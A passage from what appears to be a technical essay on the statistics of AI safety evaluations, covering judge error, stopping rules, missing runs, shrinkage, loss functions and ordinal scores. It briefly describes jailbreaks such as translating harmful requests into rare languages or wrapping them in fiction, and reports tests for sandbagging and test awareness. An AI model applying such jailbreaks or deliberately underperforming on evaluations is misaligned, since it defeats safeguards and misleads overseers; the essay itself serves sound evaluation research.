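- If ρ is unknown, four are necessary but not always enough. With four verdicts, a positive rate of 50% and ρ = 0.5 can look identical to a positive rate of 25% and ρ = 0.71, given suitable error rates.
- Five are enough for almost all combinations, unless ρ = 1.
- The judge must also flag real positives more often than negatives (J > 0). Without human labels, a judge that does the opposite leads the model to a mirror image of the truth.

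Five verdicts per response may still be too few in practice. In simulations with ρ = 0.9 and a true total error of 25%, the new model underestimated that error by about 19 percentage points even with ten verdicts per response. The problem is worse when failures are rare. If a judge always flags the same 1% of safe responses, and real failures make up 0.1% of runs, both groups are flagged every time and the verdicts can't separate them. Human labels can help distinguish the two groups. When Zhang and Martinez labelled a tenth of the answers, the average error in the estimated positive rate fell from 12 percentage points to about 3 in the settings where J was positive, although the way they chose which answers to label makes this result look better than it should.

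A verdict from a second judge can add more than another verdict from the first. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that on three of four benchmarks, two judges scoring 30 items gave more reliable results than one judge could with any number of items. But reliability here means consistency, which does not guarantee accuracy. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

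### Stopping when a failure appears

Some evaluators keep running a prompt until the model fails, at run N, and report 1/N as the failure rate. The first failure comes at run n with probability (1 − p)^(n − 1) × p, so

E[1/N] = sum over n of (1/n) × (1 − p)^(n − 1) × p = −p ln p / (1 − p).

For p = 0.1, the average estimate is about 0.256, more than two and a half times the true value. For p = 0.001, it is about seven times the true value. A failure on the first run gives an estimate of 100% and happens with probability p, so that case alone contributes p to the average. Cases where the first failure comes later push the average above p.

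Mendo (2010), in *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, credits an unbiased alternative to Haldane, who published it in 1945. The evaluator continues until the r-th failure, with r at least 2, and reports

(r − 1) / (N − 1).

The last run is a failure by design, so the formula leaves it out of both counts, which removes the bias. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, the r-th failure comes at run n with probability C(n − 1, r − 1) × p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r). Multiplying this by the estimate, (r − 1)/(n − 1), turns C(n − 1, r − 1) into C(n − 2, r − 2). The product is p times the probability that failure number r − 1 comes at run n − 1. Those probabilities add up to one over all n, so the estimate averages p.

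If the third failure comes at run 201, Haldane's estimate is 2/200, or 1%, while the plain rate is 3/201, or about 1.5%. Waiting for r failures takes r/p runs on average, or 30,000 for three failures at p = 1/10,000. But Mendo notes that, under certain conditions, one can choose r in advance so that the estimate is within a chosen factor of the truth with a chosen confidence, however small p is.

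This way of stopping also allows an unbiased estimate of the odds p/(1 − p), which is impossible with any fixed number of runs. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) uses two series of runs, one that stops after a set number of failures and another that stops after a set number of safe runs. It multiplies an estimate of p from the first series by an estimate of 1/(1 − p) from the second.

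All this assumes that the evaluator recognises a failure. With the judge from the earlier example, the first flag comes after about 92 runs on average, but the first real failure comes after 1,000. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

Stopping when the results look good creates the opposite bias. Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs, reports zero if they are all clean, and otherwise makes ten more and pools all 20. With p = 0.1, the reported rate averages 8.3%. This is too low because the extra runs dilute an unlucky start, but the evaluator never makes the extra runs that could correct a lucky one.

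### Runs that go missing

Discarding runs that crash or time out does not bias the average if safe and unsafe runs are equally likely to be discarded, but that is hard to guarantee. Suppose an agent acts unsafely in 1% of runs, and its unsafe runs take longer, so half of them time out, while only 5% of its safe runs do. Among the runs that finish, only 0.53% are unsafe.

An evaluator who records the missing runs can still bound the failure rate. In 1,000 such runs, we would expect about 55 to be missing and five to be observed failures. The failure rate would be 0.5% if all the missing runs were safe and about 6% if they were all failures. The evaluator can narrow that range only by finding out what happened in the missing runs, not by adding more runs.

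Harmful content can cause runs to go missing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models partly because submitting harmful requests for judging often led to account suspensions, which could have cut off some kinds of run more than others. Runs are also commonly lost because software can't read the judge's verdict. Zhang dropped 4.6% of verdicts for this reason and found that other ways of handling them did not change the main conclusions. In Zhang and Martinez's data, the judge's total error rate moved by up to 6 percentage points depending on whether unreadable verdicts were dropped, counted as positive or counted as negative. A shift of that size may be tolerable in a judge's error rate, but it would be far larger than a failure rate of 0.1%.

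Researchers disagree about how to count missing or unusable answers. Broadwater counts responses that the judge labels "unknown" as failures. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, exclude missing answers from the rate for final answers and separately report how many answers they recorded, because a missing answer is not a successful refusal. They compared Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning on and off. For one model size, reasoning raised the unsafe rate by 2.5 percentage points, or by 3.2 when they kept only prompts with answers in both modes. For the other three sizes, this restriction changed the difference by half a percentage point or less.

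Refusals need different treatment because a refusal is usually the safe outcome in a test with harmful prompts. If a model refuses 90% of requests, answers 8% harmlessly and fails on 2%, dropping the refusals raises the measured failure rate from 2% to 20%. The 20% figure is valid only as a measure of how often the model fails when it does not refuse.

### Reporting the best or the worst result

Choosing which finished evaluation to report can bias the estimate in a similar way to dropping runs. Suppose a developer does five evaluations of 100 runs each on a model with p = 1% and reports the lowest rate. That rate is zero about 90% of the time and averages 0.1%. A critic who reports the highest rate would get 2.2% on average. Pooling all 500 runs gives an unbiased estimate.

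Looking for the worst result is still a sensible way to find problems, provided the estimate comes from new runs. *EMPATH* (2026), a safety benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, first scored each case from a single run and then repeated some of the worst ones. Some of the low scores recurred, while others were unlucky draws.

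## Squared-error loss and its alternatives

An unbiased estimator can be far from the true value every time, as the sample mean is with 1,000 runs at p = 1/10,000. To measure how far an estimator usually is from the true value, statisticians choose a *loss function*, which assigns a penalty to each possible error, and average that penalty over repetitions of the evaluation. The most common choice is the square of the error, and its average is the *mean squared error*.

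### Why a biased estimator can win

The error T − g has a random part, T − E[T], and a fixed part, E[T] − g, which is the bias. Squaring their sum gives

(T − g)² = (T − E[T])² + 2 × bias × (T − E[T]) + bias².

Over many repetitions, the first term averages to the variance of T. The middle term averages to zero, because T is above its own expected value as much as below it. What remains is

mean squared error = variance + bias².

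A biased estimator therefore has a lower mean squared error than an unbiased one if its variance is lower by more than the square of its bias. For one prompt with n = 10 runs and x failures, the sample mean x/n has no bias and a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The *Laplace estimate*, (x + 1)/(n + 2), is the earlier rule with one imaginary failure and one imaginary safe run. It has a bias of (1 − 2p)/(n + 2) and a variance of np(1 − p)/(n + 2)².

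| True p | Estimator | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Sample mean | 0 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 0.3 | Laplace | 0.0011 | 0.0146 | 0.0157 |
| 0.01 | Sample mean | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 0.01 | Laplace | 0.0067 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |

With ten runs, the Laplace estimate reduces the error by a quarter at p = 0.3, but at p = 0.01 its error is more than seven times as large as the sample mean's. The two errors are equal where p(1 − p) = n/(8n + 4), so with ten runs the Laplace estimate has the smaller error only if p is between about 14% and 86%. More runs don't widen that range, but they bring the two estimates closer together. Most safety tests deal with failure rates well below that range.

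### Priors centred on one half

The Laplace estimate comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian evaluator starts with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p is before the test, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. The posterior mean has the smallest mean squared error of any estimate, averaged over the prior. The beta distribution is a convenient prior. Its parameters a and b act as counts of imaginary failures and safe runs, respectively, so the posterior mean is (x + a)/(n + a + b).

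The Laplace estimate has a = b = 1, which makes every p from 0 to 1 equally plausible. If p varied that way across prompts, the estimate's average squared error over ten runs would be 0.0139, against 0.0167 for the sample mean. But the mean of that prior is one half, and after ten clean runs the estimate is still 8.3%. Every symmetric beta prior (a = b) pulls the observed rate towards one half to some degree, and so does every estimator in the wide class that *Bayes-suggested solutions in binomial estimation* (1971) derives from these priors.

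An evaluator who expects rare failures could choose a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, a prior with an average of 1%. At p = 0.01 the error falls to 0.00025, a quarter of the sample mean's. At p = 0.3 it rises to 0.026, worse than either of the other two, and the estimate averages only 15.5%. This prior roughly halves the reported risk of prompts that fail much more often than the evaluator expects.

One can avoid a prior by choosing the estimator whose largest possible mean squared error is smallest. For x failures in n runs, this *minimax* estimator is (x + √n/2)/(n + √n). With ten runs, its mean squared error is 0.0144 whatever the true failure rate p is, and its estimate after no failures is 12%. The sample mean has its largest error at p = 0.5, so the minimax estimator improves on it there but has larger error when failures are rare.

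Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, base an evaluation method on posterior means. The method can also handle scores with more than two categories, such as correct, partially correct and refused. With two categories and a uniform prior, it computes the Laplace estimate for each question and averages over the questions. They tested 11 models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with up to 80 trials per problem. On one set, their method reached its final ranking of the models after about 27 trials on average, against about 49 for pass@k. It has no such advantage over the plain average. Hariri and colleagues prove that with a uniform prior the two give identical rankings, because each score is a linear function of the other.

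A safety decision usually requires knowing the level of risk as well as a ranking. With the running example's 11 failures in 1,000 runs, the uniform prior gives an estimate of (11 + 100)/1,200, or 9.25%, but the true rate is about 1.1%. The estimate's reported standard deviation is 0.8 percentage points, so the true rate is ten standard deviations away. Across 100 independent prompts, the uniform prior amounts to assuming with near certainty that the average failure probability is close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, even though the prior looks harmless for any single prompt.

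Hariri and colleagues also allow evaluators to use earlier results as the prior, such as those from an older version of the model. This would make the prior more realistic, but it can hide a regression. If the old version had 90 clean runs on a prompt and the new one fails in five of ten, the estimated failure rate is (1 + 0 + 5)/(2 + 90 + 10), or 5.9%.

### Shrinkage across prompts

The other prompts in the same test can also supply a prior. Observed failure rates vary partly because the prompts differ and partly by chance. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that even tasks with identical true probabilities can show different rates after a few attempts. *Empirical Bayes* methods estimate how much of the spread is due to chance and fit the prior to the rest.

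The usual version for failure counts is the *beta-binomial model*. It treats each prompt's failure probability as a draw from one beta distribution, and the prompt's runs as independent given that probability. Once the evaluator has estimated a and b from all the prompts together, the estimate for prompt i is

w × (x_i / n) + (1 − w) × a/(a + b), where w = n/(n + a + b).

This is called *shrinkage*, because it moves every observed rate towards the common average, a/(a + b). The rates move most of the way if the prompts seem to differ little, because a + b is then large, and hardly move if the prompts seem to differ a lot. When the common average equals the pooled failure rate, shrinkage leaves the mean over all prompts unchanged, so it is useful for estimating individual prompts' failure rates but not the fixed-benchmark target.

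Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tried a related method on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average (hits divided by official attempts) after 45 attempts to predict his average for the rest of the season. Shrinkage cut the total squared error to less than a third, from 17.56 to 5.01 on a transformed scale, and gave a better prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

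### Stein's result and why failure counts are different

There is a famous theorem behind that method. Suppose someone measures k quantities once each, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its measurement X_i, and the total mean squared error is k. James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961), multiply every measurement by the same factor instead:

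1 − (k − 2)/S, where S is the sum of the squared measurements.

If k is at least three, the total error is below k whatever the true values are, even if the quantities are unrelated. With 100 quantities whose true values are all zero, the total error is 2 instead of 100. In decision theory, the obvious estimator is *inadmissible*, meaning that another estimator is never worse and sometimes better.

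Shrinkage does not always beat observed failure rates. Suppose a model always fails on half the prompts and never on the other half. Every observed rate is then exact, and any rule that changes these rates adds error. The noise in a failure count disappears as the true failure rate approaches 0 or 1, whereas James and Stein's measurements are equally noisy whatever the true value.

The general argument starts from Johnson's 1971 theorem, which describes every admissible estimator of a single binomial probability under squared error. As stated in *Admissible Estimators of Binomial Probability and the Inverse Bayes Rule Map* (Skibinsky and Rukhin, 1989), the theorem allows such an estimator to be 0 for the lowest counts and 1 for the highest, and requires it to have the form of a Bayesian estimate in between. The sample mean meets these conditions because it is 0 after no failures and 1 after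 n failures, and a uniform distribution in Johnson's formula gives x/n for each count x in between.

Johnson's theorem covers only one prompt. Gutmann (1982), in *Stein's Paradox is Impossible in Problems with Finite Sample Space*, extends the result to many. If each separate problem has finitely many possible data sets, admissible estimators remain admissible when their losses are added. Ten runs of a prompt can produce only 11 different failure counts, so no rule beats the observed rates for every possible set of failure probabilities. Alam (1979), in *Estimation of Multinomial Probabilities*, proves that the observed shares are also admissible when a score has more than two categories.

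Admissibility is only a weak reason to choose an estimator, though. Shrinkage can still do much better for the failure probabilities that real prompts have, as it did for the baseball players. But Efron and Morris chose players with 45 attempts so that a normal approximation would work, and they checked the approximation only for probabilities between 0.15 and 0.85. Ten runs at p = 0.01 are far from those conditions. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025), which applies shrinkage to the training of language models, derives a rule for its own setting instead of using the classical formula.

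### How shrinkage can hide a dangerous prompt

Shrinkage does little harm in the running example because the prompts differ so much that the fitted prior is weak. Three prompts had six, four and one failures, and the other 97 had none. Matching the mean and variance of the observed failure rates gives a + b of about 1.4 and w = 0.88, so the worst prompt's estimated rate drops only from 60% to 53%.

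The result is different when one dangerous prompt is among many mildly unsafe ones. Suppose p = 0.1 on 99 prompts and p = 0.5 on the last, each prompt is run ten times, and the evaluator has fitted the mean and spread of p exactly. Then a + b is about 58 and w is 0.15. If the dangerous prompt fails five times in ten, its estimated failure probability is 16%.

| | Observed rates | After shrinkage |
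|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, average over 100 prompts | 0.0092 | 0.0014 |
| Mean squared error, dangerous prompt | 0.025 | 0.115 |

The average error falls by a factor of almost seven, but the error on the dangerous prompt, which matters most, rises by a factor of more than four. That prompt has a weight of only 1% in an average over 100 prompts, so the improvement on the other 99 easily outweighs its larger error.

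Efron and Morris knew of this problem and included an unusually good hitter, Roberto Clemente, to test it. He had hit .400 so far and went on to hit .346, but the shrunken estimate was .290. With k quantities, the expected squared error for a single one can be as much as k/4 times that of its plain estimate. They therefore limit how far any estimate may move. One such limit gave .351 for Clemente. In theory, it kept 80% of the improvement from shrinking and reduced the largest possible expected squared error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the plain estimate. But it made the estimate worse for another player, Thurman Munson, who had started at .178 and went on to hit .316.

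Shrinkage seems reasonable for comparing many similar prompts, as long as nobody uses the result to certify the worst one. If every prompt has the same number of runs, shrinkage does not change their order, so the evaluator can still see which prompts to test again. But a rule that flags prompts with shrunken estimates above 30% would miss the dangerous prompt described earlier.

### Rare failures hardly count

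If a prompt's failure probability p is 1/10,000 and an evaluator reports zero, the squared error is (1/10,000)², or 10⁻⁸. Reporting 31% for a prompt that fails 30% of the time gives a squared error of 10⁻⁴, which is 10,000 times as large. Yet reporting 31% instead of 30% would rarely change a decision, while reporting zero for the rare failure could mean 10,000 unexpected failures in 100 million uses.

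Squared error can even favor running no tests over real testing. At this p, the sample mean of 1,000 runs has a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/n, or about 10⁻⁷. Always reporting zero, without running any tests, has a tenth of that error. In general, always reporting zero beats the sample mean whenever p is below 1/(n + 1), which means the expected number of failures in n runs is less than about one. Squared error is therefore a poor guide for anyone who worries about rare harms.

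One fix is to divide the error by the true value, so that reporting zero gives an error of 100% however small p is. But this *relative error* rewards low reports, because an underestimate can't have an error above 100%, while a report ten times too high has an error of 900%. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster knew the true expected value each day, and another always forecast 0.05, a very low number. The second forecaster's average percentage error was about 18 times smaller.

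Under *log error*, the difference between log T and log p, a report ten times too low is as bad as one ten times too high. This suits risks that range over many orders of magnitude. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a report of zero has infinite loss. The sample mean therefore has infinite loss on average, because any fixed number of runs may all be clean. The evaluator must therefore choose a positive number to report after a clean test. After 1,000 clean runs, the Laplace estimate is about 0.1%, which is ten times too high if p is 10⁻⁴ and a million times too high if p is 10⁻⁹.

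*Quantile loss* can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates. For a chosen level τ between 0 and 1, the penalty is τ per unit of underestimation and 1 − τ per unit of overestimation. At τ = 0.9, the penalty for an underestimate is nine times that for an equally large overestimate.

### Which summary each loss makes optimal

Suppose an evaluator's posterior gives p a 70% chance of being 0.01%, a 25% chance of being 0.1% and a 5% chance of being 2%. The evaluator must choose a single number to report. Gneiting's analysis covers forecasts of quantities that one later observes, but the same mathematics applies to an uncertain p.

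| Loss | Optimal summary | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 0.132% |
| Absolute error | Median | 0.01% |
| Quantile loss, τ = 0.9 | 90% quantile | 0.1% |
| Quantile loss, τ = 0.99 | 99% quantile | 2% |
| Squared log error | Geometric mean | 0.023% |
| Absolute error divided by the true value | Median after weighting each value by 1/p | 0.01% |
| Absolute error divided by the estimate | Median after weighting each value by p | 2% |

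The reports differ by a factor of 200, although every row uses the same evidence. The squared-error result follows from the decomposition above. The expected squared error of a report t is the variance of p plus (t − mean)², which is smallest when t is the mean. For quantile loss, raising the report slightly lowers the loss by τ per unit if p is above the report and raises it by 1 − τ per unit if it is not. The two effects balance when the chance that p is at or below the report equals τ, which is the definition of the τ quantile. Absolute error is the case τ = 0.5, apart from a constant factor.

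One can also apply quantile loss to log p, and the optimal report is the same quantile. This penalizes underestimates more heavily and uses a scale on which very small probabilities matter. Gneiting argues that people who request forecasts should either state the loss in advance or name the summary they want, and the same advice would improve safety reports. No suitable loss exists for some summaries. Gneiting's example is conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure in finance that averages the worst few per cent of outcomes.

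### The case for squared error

The best argument for squared error is that minimising it gives the mean, which is often the number needed for a decision. If every failure does the same amount of harm, expected harm is proportional to the mean of p. In the example above, a million uses would cause 1,320 failures on average, but someone who used the median would plan for 100. The median does not reflect the 5% chance that p is 2%, which contributes three quarters of the expected harm.

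Squared error is also easier to break down by source than absolute error. Milletarì and Kundu show that when tasks are drawn at random from a wider population, the variance of the average success rate is the sum of the variance between tasks and the average noise within them, divided by the number of tasks. This breakdown lets an evaluator see whether more runs or more tasks would help.

Besides, one can keep the mean without accepting squared error's indifference to small probabilities. Gneiting describes a whole family of losses that make the mean optimal, including one from the economist Andrew Patton:

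p/T − log(p/T) − 1.

This loss depends only on the ratio of the truth to the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of about 6.7, one ten times too high has a loss of about 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. It seems better than squared error for comparing estimators of expected harm from rare failures.

The choice of loss within this family still matters when estimates are imperfect. At p = 1/10,000, always reporting zero has less than a hundredth of the mean squared error of the Laplace estimate from 1,000 runs, but infinitely more loss on Patton's scale. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) gives a way to check whether a comparison depends on the choice of loss. It breaks the losses that favour the mean into simple components, so a forecast that does better on every component does better under all of those losses.

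The mean is less useful when the loss from a wrong decision doesn't grow in proportion to p. Suppose a developer may release a model only if p is at most 1%, and a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a wrongful delay. Releasing then has the lower expected loss if the chance that p exceeds 1% is below 10%. In the example that chance is 5%, so the developer should release. If a wrongful release is 99 times as bad, the chance must be below 1%, so the developer should wait. The mean is 0.132% in both cases and can't distinguish them. The 90% quantile, which applies to the first case, is 0.1% and so below the 1% limit on p, while the 99% quantile, which applies to the second, is 2% and so above it.

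## Discrete scores and what their mean measures

Anyone who averages scores to estimate harm assumes that two units of score represent twice as much harm as one. Failure counts meet this assumption if every failure is equally bad, but a judge's ratings from 1 to 10 may not.

### Binary, graded and ordinal scores

The mean of binary scores estimates the probability of whatever the scoring rule counts as success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight jailbreaks, which are ways of presenting a harmful request so that it gets past a model's safety training. One of them translates the request into four languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu, and keeps the best result. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96%) when a response only had to avoid a list of refusal phrases, but in four when an LLM also had to find the response specific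 and convincing. Of 50 final responses from one model, 31 just translated the request back into English. The 96% is a good estimate of how often this attack avoids the listed phrases, but it is almost no evidence about harm.

A binary score also gives a rude remark the same weight as a working recipe for a poison. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or only on binary rates.

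Graded scores try to capture these differences. The best-known example is StrongREJECT, a test with 313 harmful prompts from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. An LLM judge decides whether the model refused, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the response is. A refusal scores 0, and any other response scores

(specific + convincing − 2) / 8,

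which runs from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth. Souly and colleagues also trained a smaller judge that gives a single rating from 1 to 5, which they rescale to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

The method doesn't ensure that these numbers are fractions of the maximum harm, although they look like them. In the smaller judge's instructions, the lowest rating means a useless answer and the highest means all the help a competent model could give. The three ratings in between share one description, partial help "of varying quality", so 0.5 need not mean half the maximum help. In the two-rating version, a very specific but wholly unconvincing response scores 0.5, and so does one that is middling on both. Souly and colleagues weighted the two ratings equally because a fitted formula would have depended too much on the responses used to fit it. They also told the judge to choose the higher rating when in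 doubt.

Across 1,361 responses, the two-rating judge's scores differed from people's by an average of 0.077 on the scale from 0 to 1. For responses that people rated above zero, the average difference was 0.196, which is most of a step on the five-level scale. Even perfect agreement would show only that the judge uses the scale as people do, not that each step adds the same amount of harm.

A rating is *ordinal* if a higher number means more of something but the gaps between numbers have no fixed size. A judge's ratings from 1 to 10 are usually ordinal, and StrongREJECT scores, though written as decimals, are closer to ordinal than they appear.

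### When the lower mean belongs to the more dangerous system

Suppose a judge rates two systems from 1 to 5, and the harm of each score rises steeply.

| Score | Harm weight | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0% | 40% |
| **Mean score** | | 3 | 2.6 |
| **Expected harm per run** | | 10 | 400 |

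System B has the lower mean score but 40 times the expected harm. These weights are extreme, but much milder weights would also make B worse. If a score of 1 is harmless, B is worse whenever a score of 5 represents more than 2.5 times as much harm as a score of 3. If harm rises by the same amount with each point, that ratio is exactly 2, so a fairly small departure from equal steps is enough to change the order.

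It is easiest to see what the mean assumes by writing expected harm in terms of exceedance rates. If w_k is the harm of score k on a scale from 1 to K, then

expected harm = w_1 + sum over k from 2 to K of (w_k − w_(k−1)) × P(score ≥ k).

A run that scores 3 includes the steps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, so it adds the harm of both. System B reaches the top score in 40% of its runs, which gives 0.4 × (1 + 9 + 90 + 900) = 400. The same formula gives the mean score when w_k = k, so that every step adds 1.

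The formula also shows when the ranking of two systems doesn't depend on the weights. If one system's exceedance rate is at least as high as the other's at every threshold, its expected harm is at least as high under any weights that rise with the score. Systems A and B don't meet this condition, because A reaches a score of 3 more often and B reaches a score of 4 more often.

### The dispute over averaging ordinal ratings

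The psychologist S. S. Stevens made the classic objection in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He classified scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale allows any relabelling that keeps the order. Replacing the scores 1 to 5 with 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 is therefore allowed, but it reverses which of the two systems has the higher mean. Stevens concluded that, strictly speaking, means require a scale with equal steps, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, while medians require only an order.

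Stevens admitted that averaging ordinal data often leads to useful results. Frederic Lord mocked the prohibition in *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953), a story in which a statistician averages the numbers on football shirts to check whether one team had received unusually low ones. The average is enough to answer that question, even though the numbers are only labels. In medical education, Geoff Norman argued in 2010 that standard tests on the means of ordinal ratings are robust enough to use. His argument is about whether the tests detect differences reliably, but a reliable difference in mean score can still rank two systems wrongly by harm, as it does for systems A and B.

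Still, such means often work. If two systems' scores have similar distributions but one system's are shifted upwards, that system's exceedance rate will be higher at every threshold, and the mean will rank the two correctly whatever the weights. Successive versions of one model may often differ in this way.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing Ordinal Data with Metric Models*, studied when it is misleading to treat the steps between ordinal ratings as equal. They found 68 articles in three psychology journals that analysed such ratings, and all of them did this. They showed that it can produce a difference where none exists, miss a real one or reverse its direction, and that averaging several ratings does not solve the problem. In their account, a rating comes from a hidden continuous quantity that the rater divides into categories. The mean can mislead when groups differ in how widely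 that quantity varies, particularly if many ratings are at one end of the scale. This is usually the case in safety tests, where most runs get the lowest score.

For example, suppose the severity of each response follows a normal distribution, and a judge scores it 1 if the severity is below 1.5, 2 if it is from 1.5 to 2.5, and so on up to 5 if it is above 4.5. A steady system has an average severity of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An erratic one has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The erratic system has a higher mean score, 1.38 against 1.16, even though its average severity is lower.

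Liddell and Kruschke would count this as a reversal, but for a safety decision the mean score arguably ranks the two systems correctly, because the erratic system scores 5 in about 1.2% of runs and the steady one almost never does. They give strong evidence against using the mean score to estimate average hidden severity, but a safety evaluator usually cares more about how often severe responses occur.

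### How Anthropic's system cards summarise ratings

Calculating an exceedance rate requires no assumption about the size of the steps between scores, but the threshold should mark a meaningful difference. For example, 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts were rated 6 or higher for awareness of being tested. According to the system card (the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model), as quoted by cheema, a rating of 1 means that the judge saw no sign of such awareness. Ratings of 2 to 5 cover weak evidence, or awareness unconnected to anything the model did. Ratings of 6 or higher mean that the evidence links the awareness to a concrete choice. The share rated 6 or higher was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

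A mean would give a move from 2 to 5 three times the weight of a move from 5 to 6, although only the second crosses a boundary described in the instructions. Anthropic's choice of summary therefore seems right. But a share of 43% is compatible with any mean from 3.15 to 7.15, depending on whether the transcripts are at the bottom or the top of their ranges. A high rating also doesn't mean that the model behaved badly, and cheema criticises the card for offering little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

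The system card for the earlier Mythos 5.1 relies mostly on means. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated investigations, had a judge score each one on several dozen kinds of behaviour, and averaged the scores, which could go up to 10. The judge scored transcripts even for behaviour unlikely to come up in them. Anthropic therefore warns that the absolute values are often hard to interpret and that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

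A model that averages 1.15 for cooperation with misuse might have scored 2 on 15% of its transcripts and 1 on the rest, or 7 on 2.5% and 1 on the rest. The second case would be far more worrying. Anthropic comments that low averages for misuse, in a version of the audit with its safeguards switched on, largely reflect willingness to give slight help, which readers could not have worked out from the averages.

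Elsewhere in the same card, Anthropic counted high scores instead. It checked 800 transcripts for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities. None scored above 1 out of 10 for this, and one scored above 2 for strange behaviour in general, because the model's output had degenerated into gibberish. A count suits such data better because one high score barely changes the mean. If one transcript had scored 8 and the other 799 had scored 1, the mean would have been 1.009.

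A third option is to report the maximum. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the Mythos 5.2 card's biology tests, in which no report by a team using the model scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He objects that Anthropic doesn't make clear what score would have triggered its next risk level. The maximum also tends to rise with the number of reports, so it is comparable only between exercises of similar size.

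### How much depends on the threshold

Consider two models with 1,000 runs each, scored on the five-level StrongREJECT scale.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Runs scoring 0 | 900 | 800 |
| Runs scoring 0.25 | 20 | 100 |
| Runs scoring 0.5 | 20 | 70 |
| Runs scoring 0.75 | 10 | 25 |
| Runs scoring 1 | 50 | 5 |
| Share at 0.25 or above | 10% | 20% |
| Share at 0.5 or above | 8% | 10% |
| Share at 0.75 or above | 6% | 3% |
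| Share at 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Mean score | 0.073 | 0.084 |

Model D looks worse at the two lower thresholds, and model C looks worse at the two higher ones. The mean score is the average of the four shares, so it doesn't show this difference. A developer who picks the threshold after seeing the table can make either model look safer, so developers have to choose it beforehand.

Published thresholds differ. Angell and colleagues count a response as harmful if the smaller StrongREJECT judge gives it at least 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues use the two-rating formula and count anything above 0.5. The two rules would be equivalent on the five-level scale, since no score lies between 0.5 and 0.75. On the scale with steps of one eighth, a response rated 4 and 3 scores 0.625, which is harmful only under Nguyen and colleagues' rule. The choice between "above 0.5" and "at least 0.5" can also matter, because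 many runs may score exactly 0.5. In the table above, switching from "above" to "at least" would raise model D's rate from 3% to 10%.

The meaning of a threshold also depends on its scale. Nguyen and colleagues also applied a cut-off of 0.5 to the risk score of a separate classifier. DeepInception, a jailbreak that wraps the request in layers of fiction, succeeded in none of 150 cases by that measure and in 56 of them by the StrongREJECT criteria.

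Splitting scores at a threshold also discards information. Suppose severity is normally distributed with a known spread, and the evaluator wants to detect a shift in its average. Splitting at the middle loses about 36% of the information in each run. Splitting at a level that only 2% of runs exceed loses about 88%, so the evaluator needs roughly eight times as many runs to get the same precision as unsplit scores would give. The loss matters less if the evaluator wants to know how often runs cross that threshold. But the share of runs rated 6 or higher on Anthropic's scale would not change if a new version's ratings mostly moved from 1 to 5, a shift the developer would probably want to know about.

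### Tables, ordinal models and harm weights

The simplest remedy is to publish the number of runs at each score. A scale from 1 to 10 needs at most ten numbers, and readers can then apply any threshold or weights they like. With the weights used for systems A and B, model C has an expected harm of 51 per run and model D about 8, although C has the lower mean score.

Liddell and Kruschke recommend *cumulative ordinal models*, which turn their account of ratings into something one can fit to data. With hidden severity normally distributed around μ with standard deviation σ, and the judge's cut-points written t_1, t_2 and so on,

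P(score ≤ k) = Φ((t_k − μ) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the same judge rates several systems, they share the cut-points, and each system has its own μ and σ. The model estimates the spacing of the cut-points from the data instead of assuming that it is equal.

However, ranking systems by μ alone would be a mistake. The mean of a normal distribution is also its median, and system B scores 1 in 60% of its runs, so B's fitted μ is in the range for a score of 1. A's is in the range for a score of 3, so B again looks safer. An evaluator should instead use the fitted model to calculate the probability of a high score. If no run has received a high score, the evaluator should treat that probability with caution, because it depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. The spacing of the cut-points doesn't measure harm either.

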